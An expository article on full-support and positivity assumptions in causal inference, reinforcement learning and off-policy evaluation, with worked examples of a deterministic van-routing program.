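# Full-support assumptions in causal inference, learning and decision theory, and what fails when agents are deterministic

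## What is full support, and why do formal methods assume it?

A probability distribution has full support if it gives every outcome under consideration a probability greater than zero. Methods in statistics, machine learning, decision theory and game theory very often assume this, openly or tacitly, because their formulas divide by a probability or take its logarithm, and neither operation is defined at zero. In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses among actions, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. Deterministic agents are common but fit this assumption badly, because they always make the same choice in the same situation, so every other action they could have taken has probability zero.

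### Distributions, supports and policies

A probability distribution assigns each possible outcome a number between 0 and 1, and these numbers add up to 1. Its support is the set of outcomes with positive probability. A distribution has full support if this set includes every outcome that a method needs to consider. For a method that considers the six faces of a die, a fair die has full support even though it can never show a seven. A die loaded so that it always lands on six does not, because its support contains only that face.

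Full support has to be worded differently for continuous quantities, such as the dose of a drug. Hájek (2003), in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, proves that any ordinary probability function on an uncountable set of outcomes, such as the real numbers between 0 and 1, leaves uncountably many sets of outcomes without positive probability. Statisticians therefore require a positive density, which is the height of the curve under which area gives probability. Ring and Schomaker (2025), in *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Positivity Issues*, state the condition this way for continuous treatments.

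A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Suppose a program sends a delivery van to a shop every morning, either over a bridge or through a tunnel. A stochastic policy might give the bridge probability 0.8 and the tunnel 0.2. A deterministic policy gives one route probability 1 and the other 0. *Connecting Stochastic Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats deterministic policies as special cases of stochastic ones that put all the probability on a single action, so the same notation covers both.

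In a Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step choice, an agent sees the current state, acts, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Murphy (2024) notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that every finite process of this kind has at least one deterministic optimal policy. A designer who knows the environment and wants only the highest expected reward therefore does not need to randomise.

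### Conditional probability and the fraction 0/0

The conditional probability of H given E, written P(H | E), is the probability that H and E are both true divided by the probability of E. Labrecque (2026), in *How do causal assumptions work?*, suggests reading the vertical bar as "among". In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003), about 16.6 million Americans were 75 or older at the start of 2000 and about 1.36 million of them died that year, so the probability of death among this group was 1.36/16.6, or 0.082. The definition applies only when P(E) is greater than zero.

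Now let the van's program follow a deterministic policy, always the bridge, for 100 mornings. The reward is arrival on time.

| Action | On time | Late | Mornings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (bridge) | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| b (tunnel) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the bridge, P(reward | a) is 60/100 divided by 100/100, which is 0.6. For the tunnel, P(reward | b) is 0/100 divided by 0/100, or 0/0. This is undefined, not zero, because every number x satisfies x × 0 = 0. The records are therefore equally consistent with a tunnel that always gets the van there on time and one that never does.

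A table of hospitals in Labrecque's tutorial has the same gap. No hospital outside the top ("tertiary") tier ran a certain prenatal programme, so the table lists neonatal deaths under the programme in those hospitals as "NA". *A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability* gives a sharper counter-example. A patient's final outcome equals their starting value, 0 or 1, plus one if they receive treatment, and no one receives treatment in the observed regime. A formula that predicts 0 for every treated patient fits those data perfectly, though the correct outcomes are 1 and 2.

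The question about the tunnel is still sensible, and a traffic engineer may well know the answer. Hájek takes such cases as evidence that the ratio is not what conditional probability means. He treats conditional probability as basic, and the ratio constrains it only where the denominator is positive. Most methods in use keep the ratio and assume that the denominator is never zero.

Bayes' theorem rearranges the same ratio. The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence comes in, and the likelihood is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The posterior, which is the probability of the hypothesis after the evidence comes in, equals the prior times the likelihood, divided by the overall probability of the evidence. In the American example, the prior probability of dying was 0.00873, the likelihood (the share of the dead who were 75 or older) was 0.57,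 and the probability of being that old was 0.06036, so the posterior is 0.082, the same as before.

### Four places where a zero can sit

The van's program can involve a zero in four different places, and different fields worry about different ones.

The zero probability shows up most plainly in the data, because the log has no mornings when the program chose the tunnel. This is a problem for statisticians who want to estimate what would have happened in the tunnel, or how another routing program would have performed.

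A prior can also contain a zero. An engineer may start with several hypotheses about the tunnel and give probability zero to "it is on time nine days in ten". Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so evidence that is possible under the other hypotheses cannot raise this probability above zero. Philosophers call a probability function regular if it gives zero only to contradictions and one only to logical truths. Cromwell's rule is the practical advice to keep one's probabilities regular.

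An agent's beliefs about its own actions can also lack full support. A program that represents its own routing rule gives probability zero to "the van takes the tunnel today", and if it evaluates the tunnel by conditioning on that event, it gets 0/0. Hájek also mentions the possibility that a person who is still deliberating has no probability for the action, not even zero.

Finally, someone else may have a model of the agent. The shopkeeper has watched the van for months and is certain that it will come over the bridge. If it comes out of the tunnel one morning, the shopkeeper has to revise their beliefs after an event that had probability zero.

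One deterministic rule can produce the zeros in the log, in the program's model of itself and in the shopkeeper's forecast. The zero in the engineer's prior doesn't depend on that rule, and would remain even if the van used both routes every week. Full support can also hold in the forecast and fail in the log. For example, a cautious shopkeeper might give the tunnel a five per cent chance although the program never uses it.

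### Structural zeros and sampling zeros

In causal inference, full support is called positivity, which means that each action of interest has positive probability in every relevant group. Labrecque writes the condition as 0 < Pr(A=1 | L=l) < 1 for every observed l, where A is 1 if a unit receives the treatment and 0 if it does not, and L labels the groups.

An empty cell in a table may mean that the action cannot occur in that group (a structural zero) or that it could have occurred but didn't in this sample (a sampling zero). Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, show that the data alone may not settle which it is. Their sample has a group of fifteen people, all of whom took the action. In one imagined population, nobody of that type can go without it. In another, each has a one per cent chance of going without it. The paper calls the researchers "unlucky" in the second case,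 but fifteen such people would all take the action about 86 per cent of the time. Researchers therefore need background knowledge to tell the two cases apart.

Collecting more data tends to fill a sampling zero, at least when there are few groups, but it never fills a structural zero.

Most of the stock examples of structural zeros come from medicine, but their probabilities may not be exactly zero. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data* explains that stroke guidelines rule out clot-dissolving drugs for patients who arrive more than 24 hours after the event. But doctors make mistakes and patients ignore instructions, so guidelines are not always followed. Ring and Schomaker conclude that true structural zeros are extremely rare and that most supposed ones are very small probabilities. Zivich and colleagues accept that patients with a penicillin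 allergy may be given penicillin by mistake, but still call the violation structural.

Software is a better example because a program that always picks the bridge will, barring a fault, still pick it on the ten-thousandth morning. The van could physically use the tunnel, so that action is possible in the everyday sense, but it is impossible under the policy that generated the log. Its zero probability is structural relative to that policy, and only changing the policy would make it positive.

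### Positive, and bounded away from zero

A positive probability can still be too small to be useful. Suppose the program takes the tunnel with probability 1/2 on the first morning, 1/4 on the second, 1/8 on the third, and so on. The tunnel has positive probability every day, yet the expected number of tunnel trips over an unlimited run is only one. These probabilities are not bounded away from zero, because they eventually fall below any fixed positive number, such as 0.01.

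D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) distinguish two assumptions in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*. Overlap requires the probability of treatment to lie strictly between 0 and 1. Strict overlap requires it to lie between η and 1 − η for some constant η > 0. The stronger assumption matters because the formula for the best achievable precision divides by this probability, p, and 1/p is 2 when p is 1/2 but 1,000 when p is 1/1,000. It is also much stronger than overlap. If a background variable is normally distributed among both the treated and the untreated, strict overlap holds only if the two distributions are identical.

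When positivity holds and there are finitely many groups and actions, the smallest of the probabilities is a floor above zero, and the only question is how low it is. *Feasible Dose-Response Curves for Continuous Treatments Under Positivity Violations* (2025) uses the term "near violations" for cases where positivity holds but probabilities are so close to zero that estimates lose precision and may become unstable.

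Authors use these terms inconsistently, so the formula is a safer guide than the name. Zivich and colleagues include a minimum probability above zero in their definition of positivity. *Propensity score weighting across counterfactual worlds* (2025) describes probabilities as "bounded away from zero and one" but then writes the weaker condition, strictly between 0 and 1. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, assume full support for the policy that generated their data and add that they need no particular minimum above zero. They give typical reasons for the assumption. It ensures that the learning problem has an answer, since data never contain actions outside the support, and it simplifies the presentation.

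### Absolute continuity and KL divergence

Many methods that compare two distributions need only absolute continuity, which is weaker than full support. A distribution P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q if every event with probability zero under Q also has probability zero under P. With finitely many outcomes, this means that the support of P lies inside the support of Q. The relation isn't symmetric, since "always the bridge" is absolutely continuous with respect to "toss a coin", but not the other way round. If Q has full support, every P is absolutely continuous with respect to it, which is why authors so often assume full support. Off-policy evaluation, which uses the records of an old policy to estimate how a new one would perform, relies on the same relation.

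The commonest measure of the difference between two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) )

The sum runs over all outcomes x. When developers train language models on human feedback, P is the new version of the model and Q is a reference policy (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). They subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward to keep the new version near the reference, which is usually the supervised fine-tuned model (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

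Suppose the new policy takes the bridge with probability 0.9 and the tunnel with probability 0.1. Its divergence from a reference that takes each with probability 0.5 is 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 in natural logarithms. If the reference takes the tunnel one time in a million, the divergence is about 1.06. If the reference never takes the tunnel, the second term is 0.1 log(0.1/0), so the divergence is infinite. The proof in *ReFORM* (2026) uses the same argument. It splits the sum into the actions that the reference never takes and the rest, and the first part is infinite whatever the value of the second. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) concludes that a policy which maximises reward minus this penalty gives positive probability only to actions that the reference might also take.

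If the two policies are swapped, the divergence is finite. The tunnel term becomes 0 log(0/0.1), which is zero by convention, and the divergence of "always the bridge" from the 0.9/0.1 policy is about 0.11. *IncentRL* (2026) derives that if Q gives every outcome a probability of at least q, then KL(P‖Q) is at most log(1/q) for any P. With a floor q of one in a million, this bound is 13.8.

### Softmax, temperature and epsilon-exploration

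A softmax is a formula that turns any list of scores into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

softmax(zᵢ) = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

A softmax never gives an outcome a probability of exactly zero, because the exponential of any real number is positive. *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (2016) describes this as a limitation in applications where exact zeros are useful, and proposes an alternative that can return them. Language models use a softmax to turn scores for possible next words into probabilities. If the scores are the estimated values of actions, the result is a Boltzmann policy, and a model of choice that uses this policy treats the agent as Boltzmann-rational.

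Temperature is a positive number τ that divides every score before the exponential is taken. Raising it makes the probabilities more even, and lowering it concentrates them on the highest-scoring option. The support stays full at any temperature above zero. The formula is undefined at zero, so by convention "temperature zero" means always taking the highest-scoring option, which is a deterministic policy as long as a fixed rule breaks ties.

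Epsilon-exploration adds chance to a deterministic policy. The agent takes the action it currently rates best with probability 1 − ε, and picks from all the actions at random with probability ε. *Agent Spaces* (2021) notes that ε = 0 gives the original deterministic agent and ε = 1 gives a uniformly random one.

Murphy compares the two kinds of randomness for a choice between two actions, with ε = 0.1 and a temperature of 1. The table shows the probability of choosing the worse action, with a column added for the deterministic policy.

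| Estimated values | Deterministic | Epsilon-exploration | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 and 5.1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 4 and 6 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 1 and 9 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.0003 |

In Murphy's table, which is rounded to two places, the last softmax entry is 0.00. Epsilon-exploration gives every action a probability of at least ε divided by the number of actions, however low its estimated value. Softmax also gives every action a positive probability, but an action's probability approaches zero as its value falls further below the best action's.

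## Can the effect of an action be identified if the data never contain it?

A quantity is identified if the assumptions and the distribution of the data allow only one value for it. The effect of an action that never occurs in the data is not identified unless the assumptions already determine it. A deterministic policy that responds to its surroundings takes some actions in certain circumstances and never in others. Whether the effect of such an action is identified depends on which variables influence which, and researchers usually represent these influences with a causal graph.

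### Causal graphs and the do operator

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and following the arrows never leads back to the same variable. Suppose the van's program now checks the traffic before it picks a route. Traffic (Z) affects the route (X) and whether the van is on time (Y), and the route also affects Y, so the arrows are Z → X, Z → Y and X → Y. For now, the program's choice of route is still partly random.

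| Traffic | Share of mornings | Chance that the program picks the tunnel | On time by bridge | On time by tunnel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Heavy | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

In the log, the van is on time on 72 per cent of tunnel mornings and 82 per cent of bridge mornings. The tunnel looks worse because the program mostly uses it in heavy traffic.

Judea Pearl's notation do(x) distinguishes acting from observing. P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y if someone sets X to x from outside, which deletes the arrows into X and leaves every other mechanism alone. P(y | tunnel) is the probability of y on mornings when the program picked the tunnel, while P(y | do(tunnel)) is the probability of y if the van were sent that way every morning. Hwang, Choe and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Positivity Condition for Causal Inference* that P(y | do(x)) has a definite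 value in a causal model whether or not x ever occurs. Causal decision theory relies on this to evaluate acts that an agent is certain not to perform. If x never occurs in the data, the difficulty is in working out that value from the data.

### The adjustment formula

If Z accounts for every common cause of the route and the outcome, the adjustment formula recovers P(y | do(x)) from ordinary records. The derivation takes three lines:

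1. P(y | do(x)) = Σz P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x))
2. P(y | do(x)) = Σz P(y | do(x), z) P(z)
3. P(y | do(x)) = Σz P(y | x, z) P(z)

Line 1 is ordinary probability theory. Line 2 holds because the route does not affect the traffic. Line 3 replaces an action with an observation, which is valid because, among mornings with the same traffic, those when the program happened to pick the tunnel are just like those when someone else imposes it. **This step needs P(x | z) > 0** for every z that can occur. Without it, P(y | x, z) is 0/0.

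For the van, the formula gives 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.76 for the tunnel and 0.66 for the bridge, which reverses the ranking in the raw log.

If the program is instead deterministic, taking the tunnel when traffic is heavy and the bridge when it is light, the log has no tunnel trips in light traffic. The heavy mornings still contribute 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, but the light mornings contribute 0.6 times an unknown number.

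### Two models that agree on all the data

Pearl's do-calculus is a set of three rules for turning expressions that contain do into expressions that don't. Under positivity it is sound (its results are correct) and complete (it finds every effect that the graph and the data identify). Algorithms that automate this take only the graph as input, so they can classify an effect as identifiable even when the formula they return is undefined for the data at hand.

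*Revisiting the General Identifiability Problem* (Kivva, Mokhtarian and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example in which the problem is more than an undefined formula. The example has two binary actions, X1 and X2, and two binary outcomes, Y1 and Y2. X1 affects Y1, and X2 affects Y2. A hidden fair coin, U1, affects both actions, and another, U2, affects both outcomes. According to the standard algorithms, the joint effect of X1 and X2 on the outcomes is identifiable from this graph.

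In both of the models that Kivva and colleagues build, X1 and X2 simply copy U1. The data therefore contain only the cases where both actions are 0 and where both are 1. The models differ in how often each outcome matches U2:

- In Model 1, Y1 matches U2 with probability 1/3 whatever X1 is. Y2 matches U2 with probability 1/3 if X2 = 0 and 2/3 if X2 = 1.
- In Model 2, Y1 matches U2 with probability 2/3 if X1 = 0 and 1/3 if X1 = 1. Y2 matches U2 with probability 2/3 whatever X2 is.

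The two outcomes are equal if both match U2 or if neither does. When X1 = X2 = 0, they are equal with probability 1/9 + 4/9 = 5/9 in Model 1 and 4/9 + 1/9 = 5/9 in Model 2. The other rows of the table follow in the same way.

| X1, X2 | Share of the data | P(Y1 = Y2), Model 1 | P(Y1 = Y2), Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1/2 | 5/9 | 5/9 |
| 1, 1 | 1/2 | 4/9 | 4/9 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 4/9 | 5/9 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 5/9 | 4/9 |

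Since U2 is a fair coin, "both 0" and "both 1" are equally likely, so these figures fix the whole joint distribution of the outcomes. The models agree on everything that anyone could ever observe. But under do(X1 = 0, X2 = 1), the probability that Y1 and Y2 are both 0 is 2/9 in Model 1 and 5/18 in Model 2. (The paper prints 4/9 and 5/9 for this event. Those are the probabilities that Y1 = Y2, and the slip does not affect the argument.)

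In Model 1 only X2 affects the outcome, and in Model 2 only X1 does. The two actions always change together, so the data cannot show which model is right.

The example also undermined an algorithm that Lee and colleagues published in 2019 for combining observational and experimental data without assuming positivity. For this graph, the algorithm returns P(y1 | x1, x2) P(y2 | y1, x1, x2), which is undefined at X1 = 0, X2 = 1. Adding positivity to the definition would have made the algorithm's answers valid, but the completeness proof would then have failed because it used models in which one variable is always zero. Kivva and colleagues replaced the algorithm with one that is sound and complete under positivity.

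The failure shows up as 0/0 in discrete data but can go unnoticed in continuous data. *Notes on Forré's Notion of Conditional Independence and Causal Calculus* (Chen, 2026) gives an example, restated here in medical terms. A doctor sets each patient's dose exactly equal to a severity score, which follows a standard normal distribution. The outcome is the dose plus the severity plus standard normal noise. Severity is the only common cause, so the graph permits adjustment for it. But dose and severity are equal in every record, so "twice the dose" predicts the mean outcome exactly as well as "dose plus severity".

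Suppose someone sets everyone's dose to 1. Adjustment with "dose plus severity" gives the true distribution of outcomes, which has mean 1 and variance 2, while adjustment with "twice the dose" gives mean 2 and variance 1. A regression package that drops one of two identical columns could easily return the wrong answer. Absolute continuity fails here because the adjustment formula needs outcomes for combinations of dose and severity that have probability zero under the joint distribution of the data.

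### Weaker positivity conditions

Textbooks usually assume strict positivity, which means that every combination of values of the observed variables has positive probability. Most derivations need only a weaker assumption. Hwang and colleagues work out what each rule of the do-calculus requires. In the table, x stands for actions already in force and w for other observations that the expression conditions on.

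| Rule | What it permits | Sufficient positivity condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drop the observation z | P(z, w \| do(x)) > 0 |
| 2 | Replace the action do(z) with the observation z | P(z, w \| do(x)) > 0 |
| 3 | Drop the action do(z) | P(w \| do(x)) > 0 |

Each rule also has a d-separation condition on the graph. A set of variables d-separates two others if it blocks every path through which the two could be associated.

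An unsupported action is a problem for Rule 2, because the rule's condition includes the action's own probability. Rule 3 has no such requirement, so an action that cannot affect the outcome can be dropped even if nobody ever takes it. In the two-coin example, someone who knew that X1 had no effect on Y1 could drop do(X1 = 0) and read the answer, 2/9, from the cases where X2 = 1.

The condition for Rule 3 is slightly too weak when w is an effect of z. If w always copies z, then w = 1 may be common in the data, but it cannot happen after do(z = 0), so one side of the equation is undefined. Chen and Mooij (2026), in *Complete Causal Identification from Ancestral Graphs under Selection Bias*, avoid this by requiring positivity both with and without the extra action.

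A derivation is valid if the data meet the conditions for all its steps. For the adjustment formula, this recovers exactly the condition that P(x | z) > 0 for every z that can occur. Hwang and colleagues also give an algorithm, IDENTIFY+, that returns a formula and the positivity condition under which it holds.

All these conditions are sufficient, but nobody has a general account of which ones are necessary. Chen and Mooij wrote in March 2026 that this problem "remains open". In October 2026 Chen applied a necessary condition to a single rule with continuous variables, which is a narrower problem than determining when a whole effect is identifiable. A researcher whose data do not meet a published condition therefore cannot conclude that the effect is unidentifiable. Proving that it is unidentifiable requires a pair of models like those of Kivva and colleagues.

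Chen and Darwiche (2024), however, prove in *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies* that if an action can influence the outcome in the graph without acting through another of the actions under study, its effect can be identified only if one assumes that the action has positive probability. The original program always took the bridge, so the effect of taking the tunnel cannot be identified from the graph alone.

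### Different formulas need different data

An action that occurs only in some circumstances leaves more room, because one effect may have several formulas. The adjustment formula is also known as the back-door formula, since it deals with paths that enter the action from behind, through its causes. The front-door formula uses a mediator, which is a variable on the path from the action to the outcome:

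P(y | do(x)) = Σz P(z | x) Σx′ P(y | x′, z) P(x′)

Here z runs over the values of the mediator and x′ over all the actions.

Suppose half the van's loads are frozen food and half are dry goods. The program always sends dry goods through the tunnel and frozen food over the bridge. The route affects the journey time, and both the journey time and the type of cargo affect whether the load sells that day.

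| Cargo and route | Chance of a short journey | Sells after a short journey | Sells after a long journey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, tunnel | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Frozen, bridge | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Adjusting for cargo fails because no frozen load ever went through the tunnel, but the front-door formula works. Averaged over both types of cargo, a load sells with probability 0.85 after a short journey and 0.45 after a long one. Journeys through the tunnel are short 80 per cent of the time, so if every load went that way, 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.77 of them would sell. If every load went over the bridge, 0.61 of them would sell.

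Although the policy is fully deterministic, the log is enough to identify the effect of the alternative, because journey times vary by chance on both routes. This requires assuming that the route affects sales only through the journey time, and that cargo has no effect of its own on the journey time. The log is not enough to test whether cargo slows the van down, because cargo and route always change together.

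The front-door formula can also fail where adjustment succeeds. It requires every journey time possible on the chosen route to occur also on the other routes in use. If tunnel journeys were never long, the formula for the bridge would need sales figures for long tunnel journeys, which wouldn't exist. Adjusting for cargo would still work if the program sometimes sent each type of cargo by each route.

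Hwang and colleagues construct a case of each kind. They also give two models of a front-door graph that agree on all the data. In these data, the mediator is 1 only when the action is 1. If someone sets the mediator to 1, the probability that the action is 0 and the outcome is 1 is 0.1 in one model and 0.4 in the other.

Whether the effect can be identified also depends on which variables we adjust for. Suppose the program that takes the tunnel only in heavy traffic relies on a radio bulletin that is sometimes wrong. Adjusting for the bulletin fails, because the van never takes the tunnel after a report of light traffic. Adjusting for the actual traffic works, because the van took the tunnel on some light mornings when the bulletin was wrong. Hwang and colleagues study graphs in which adjusting for either of two variables would be enough and the action responds to only one of them. They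 prove that if positivity holds for the variable the action responds to, it also holds for the other, but the reverse is not always true.

### When known determinism helps

Chen and Darwiche call a variable functional if its causes determine it completely. They assume that the researcher knows which variables are functional but not the functions themselves. One of their examples is the legal driving age, which depends on the country.

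Suppose a hidden variable B affects both the action X and the outcome Y, and an observed variable A affects B. Normally the effect of X on Y would not be identifiable, because B confounds it. But if A determines B, everyone with the same value of A also has the same value of B, so adjusting for A is enough, and P(y | do(x)) = Σa P(y | a, x) P(a). For instance, a study of teenage drivers that records the country doesn't also need to record that country's driving age.

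It helps here that a background variable is deterministic, but the action must still vary within each value of A, so this result doesn't help with a log in which A determines the action. Determinism also doesn't always help. Chen and Darwiche prove that if every functional variable has at least one hidden cause, knowing that these variables are functional doesn't change what is identifiable.

Determinism also conflicts with strict positivity. If A determines B and the data contain both, some combinations of their values are impossible, so algorithms that assume strict positivity don't apply directly. Chen and Darwiche remove functional variables from the graph, where this is safe, by connecting their causes straight to their effects. The standard algorithms can then be applied to the remaining graph.

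A second paper by Chen and Darwiche, *Constrained Identifiability of Causal Effects* (2024), treats both positivity and determinism as restrictions on a set of models. An effect is identifiable if all models in the set that give the same distribution of the data also give the same effect. Additional knowledge narrows the set, so it can make an effect identifiable but never unidentifiable. The observed distribution can itself count as such knowledge. The paper proves that one effect is unidentifiable across all positive distributions taken together but identifiable for some particular ones.

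### Faithfulness

So far the graph has been given, but researchers often have to learn it from data. Most methods for doing so assume faithfulness, meaning that variables are independent in the data only where the graph implies it. Deterministic relations violate this assumption. If the van takes the tunnel exactly when the traffic is heavy, the route never varies among mornings with the same traffic, so it is independent of punctuality given the traffic. A method that assumes faithfulness would delete the arrow from route to punctuality, as if the route made no difference.

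D-separation, with a capital D, is a version of d-separation that allows for this. Chen and Darwiche's formulation starts with the set of variables being held fixed, adds functional variables whose causes are all in the set until none remain, and then applies ordinary d-separation with the enlarged set held fixed. When traffic is held fixed, the route joins the set, so its independence from punctuality no longer counts as evidence against the arrow.

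Scott Garrabrant's finite factored sets, introduced in 2021, don't use a causal graph. They represent the possible states of the world as combinations of separate factors. A variable's history is the smallest set of factors that determines its value, and one variable comes before another if its history is a proper subset of the other's. Functions of variables also count as variables, so a fact such as "X is independent of whether X equals Y" can be evidence about which came first. The approach still needs its own version of the faithfulness assumption, and neither finite factored sets nor d-separation can supply the missing outcomes for the tunnel.

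### Bounds

Even without further assumptions, the data may still put bounds on the effect. Suppose an outcome always lies between 0 and 1. One group makes up 80 per cent of the population, and some of its members receive a treatment. The group's mean outcome under treatment is 0.6. The other 20 per cent never receive the treatment, so their mean outcome under it is unknown, but it must lie between 0 and 1. If everyone were treated, the population's mean outcome would be 0.8 × 0.6 plus 0.2 times that unknown mean, which is between 0.48 and 0.68.

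The width of the interval is the share of the population without support times the range of the outcome. For the program that takes the tunnel only in heavy traffic, the chance of being on time if the van always took the tunnel lies between 0.28 and 0.88. For the program that always takes the bridge, it lies between 0 and 1.

Further assumptions can tighten the bounds. Assuming that the tunnel is at least as reliable in light traffic as in heavy traffic raises the lower bound from 0.28 to 0.70. This assumption is plausible, but the log contains no evidence for it. If a rule switches actions at a cutoff, analysts can also compare cases just above and below it, but this only gives the effect near the cutoff.

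### Asking about smaller changes

Another option is to ask a question that researchers can answer with the data they have. They need data on treatment in every group to estimate the effect of treating everyone, but not to estimate the effect of making treatment somewhat more common wherever it already happens.

An incremental propensity score intervention multiplies everyone's odds of treatment by a constant δ, so a treatment probability of p becomes δp / (δp + 1 − p). With δ = 2, a probability of 0.2 becomes 1/3. Probabilities of 0 and 1 don't change, so estimating the intervention's effect never requires outcomes for a combination of covariates and treatment that has probability zero.

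The method is uninformative for a deterministic policy, because no value of δ changes the policy and the estimated effect of the intervention is exactly zero. It suits populations in which some people have a real chance of either action and others do not.

Modified treatment policies apply the same idea to quantities such as doses or times. They change each person's actual treatment by a small amount, for example by making every operation five minutes shorter. Estimating the effect requires data on similar patients whose operations were that short. This fails if a rule fixes the quantity exactly. For example, if a van always leaves at 7:00, there are no data on leaving at 6:55.

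### Separable effects

Some actions have parts that always occur together, like X1 and X2 in the example with the two coins. Patients who have a certain operation receive both surgery and an anaesthetic, and other patients receive neither. Suppose researchers want to know how much harm the anaesthetic does by lowering blood pressure. No patient has had the surgery without the anaesthetic, so the researchers can't make a direct comparison.

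The theory of separable effects assumes that the two parts of the operation, the anaesthetic and the surgery, work through different paths. Suppose the anaesthetic affects recovery only by changing blood pressure, while the surgery affects recovery directly and doesn't change blood pressure. Suppose also that the patients who had the operation and those who didn't are otherwise comparable, and that blood pressure and recovery have no other common causes. Researchers can then estimate recovery after surgery without the anaesthetic by combining the distribution of blood pressure among patients who had no operation with the recovery rates at each blood pressure among those who did.

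For example, suppose 30 per cent of operated patients and 10 per cent of the others have low blood pressure. Among operated patients, 60 per cent of those with low blood pressure recover, as do 90 per cent of the rest. The actual recovery rate after surgery is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.81. With an anaesthetic that did not affect blood pressure, it would be 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.87.

This calculation also requires positivity, in that every level of blood pressure found without the operation must also occur with it. The assumption about the paths is harder to defend because surgery causes blood loss, which also lowers blood pressure. Some of the six-point difference may therefore be due to the surgery. Records in which surgery and anaesthetic always occur together cannot separate their effects, but a trial of an anaesthetic that doesn't affect blood pressure could.

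## Can a new policy be judged from the records of a deterministic one?

Companies and hospitals use off-policy evaluation to judge a new policy from old records when trying it out would be expensive or risky. The policy that produced the records is the logging policy, and the new one is the target policy. The standard estimator works only if the logging policy has some chance of taking every action that the target policy might take, and a deterministic logging policy meets this condition only where the two policies agree. *Breaking Determinism* (2025) describes this problem in online advertising, where the highest bidder in an ad auction wins with probability one, so the log contains no data on how another advertisement would have done in its place.

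### Inverse propensity weighting

Most of this research uses a model called a contextual bandit. A system observes a situation s, takes an action a and receives a reward r, and its action has no effect on later situations. Write π₀(a | s) for the logging policy's probability of an action, also called its propensity, and π(a | s) for the target policy's. Inverse propensity weighting multiplies each recorded reward by an importance weight and averages over the n records:

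V̂(π) = (1/n) Σ rᵢ × π(aᵢ | sᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ | sᵢ)

The partly random van program from the previous section picks the tunnel with probability 0.1 in light traffic and 0.8 in heavy traffic. The target policy is to use the tunnel every morning. In 1,000 mornings, the program will make about 60 tunnel trips in light traffic, 48 of them on time, and each trip has weight 1/0.1 = 10. It will make about 320 in heavy traffic, 224 of them on time, each with weight 1/0.8 = 1.25. Bridge trips have weight zero. The estimate is (48 × 10 + 224 × 1.25) / 1,000 = 0.76, which matches the result from the adjustment formula.

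The proof that the estimator is unbiased takes two lines. Let r(s, a) be the average reward of an action in a situation, and let Σ′ be a sum over only those actions that the logging policy might take there, since no others can appear in the log:

1. E[V̂(π)] = Σs P(s) Σ′a π₀(a | s) × [π(a | s) / π₀(a | s)] × r(s, a)
2. E[V̂(π)] = Σs P(s) Σ′a π(a | s) r(s, a)

The true value of the target policy is line 2 with the sum taken over all actions. The two are equal if the logging policy might take every action that the target policy might take. This condition is absolute continuity, although Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) call it full support in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*. A learner that searches among softmax policies needs full support in the literal sense, where the logging policy might take any action, because softmax policies never rule an action out.

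Without this condition, line 2 leaves out the unsupported actions. **The bias is therefore minus the reward that the target policy would earn on unsupported actions:**

bias = −Σs P(s) Σ(unsupported a) π(a | s) r(s, a)

### Missing actions count as zero reward

Now suppose the program is deterministic and takes the tunnel in heavy traffic and the bridge in light traffic. The estimator in effect gives every missing trip a reward of zero, which can be a good or bad score depending on the scale. If being on time scores 1 and being late scores 0, every missing trip counts as late, and the estimate equals the lower bound from the previous section. Changing the scores to 0 for on time and −1 for late preserves the same information, but every missing trip then counts as on time.

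| Policy | True value (1 or 0) | Estimate | True value (0 or −1) | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the log | 0.82 | 0.82 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| Always the tunnel | 0.76 | 0.28 | −0.24 | −0.12 |
| Always the bridge | 0.66 | 0.54 | −0.34 | −0.06 |
| Opposite of the log | 0.60 | 0 | −0.40 | 0 |

On the second scale, the estimates rank the four policies in exactly the wrong order. The policy that chooses the opposite of the logged action every morning gets a perfect score because there are no records of it being late.

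Sachdeva and colleagues measure this problem by support divergence, the average probability that a target policy gives to unsupported actions. It is 0.6 for "always the tunnel" and 1 for the opposite policy. In their example, rewards run from −1 to 0, and the average reward is −0.1 for a good policy and −0.7 for a bad one. If the bad policy has a support divergence of 0.6 or more, a learner that picks the policy with the highest estimated reward may pick the bad one, even with infinite data.

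For example, suppose that the log fully supports the good policy, and that the bad policy puts 0.6 of its probability on unsupported actions that each earn −1. These actions contribute −0.6 to its true value, and its other actions contribute −0.1. The estimator omits the −0.6, so both policies score −0.1. If the divergence were slightly larger, the bad policy could score higher.

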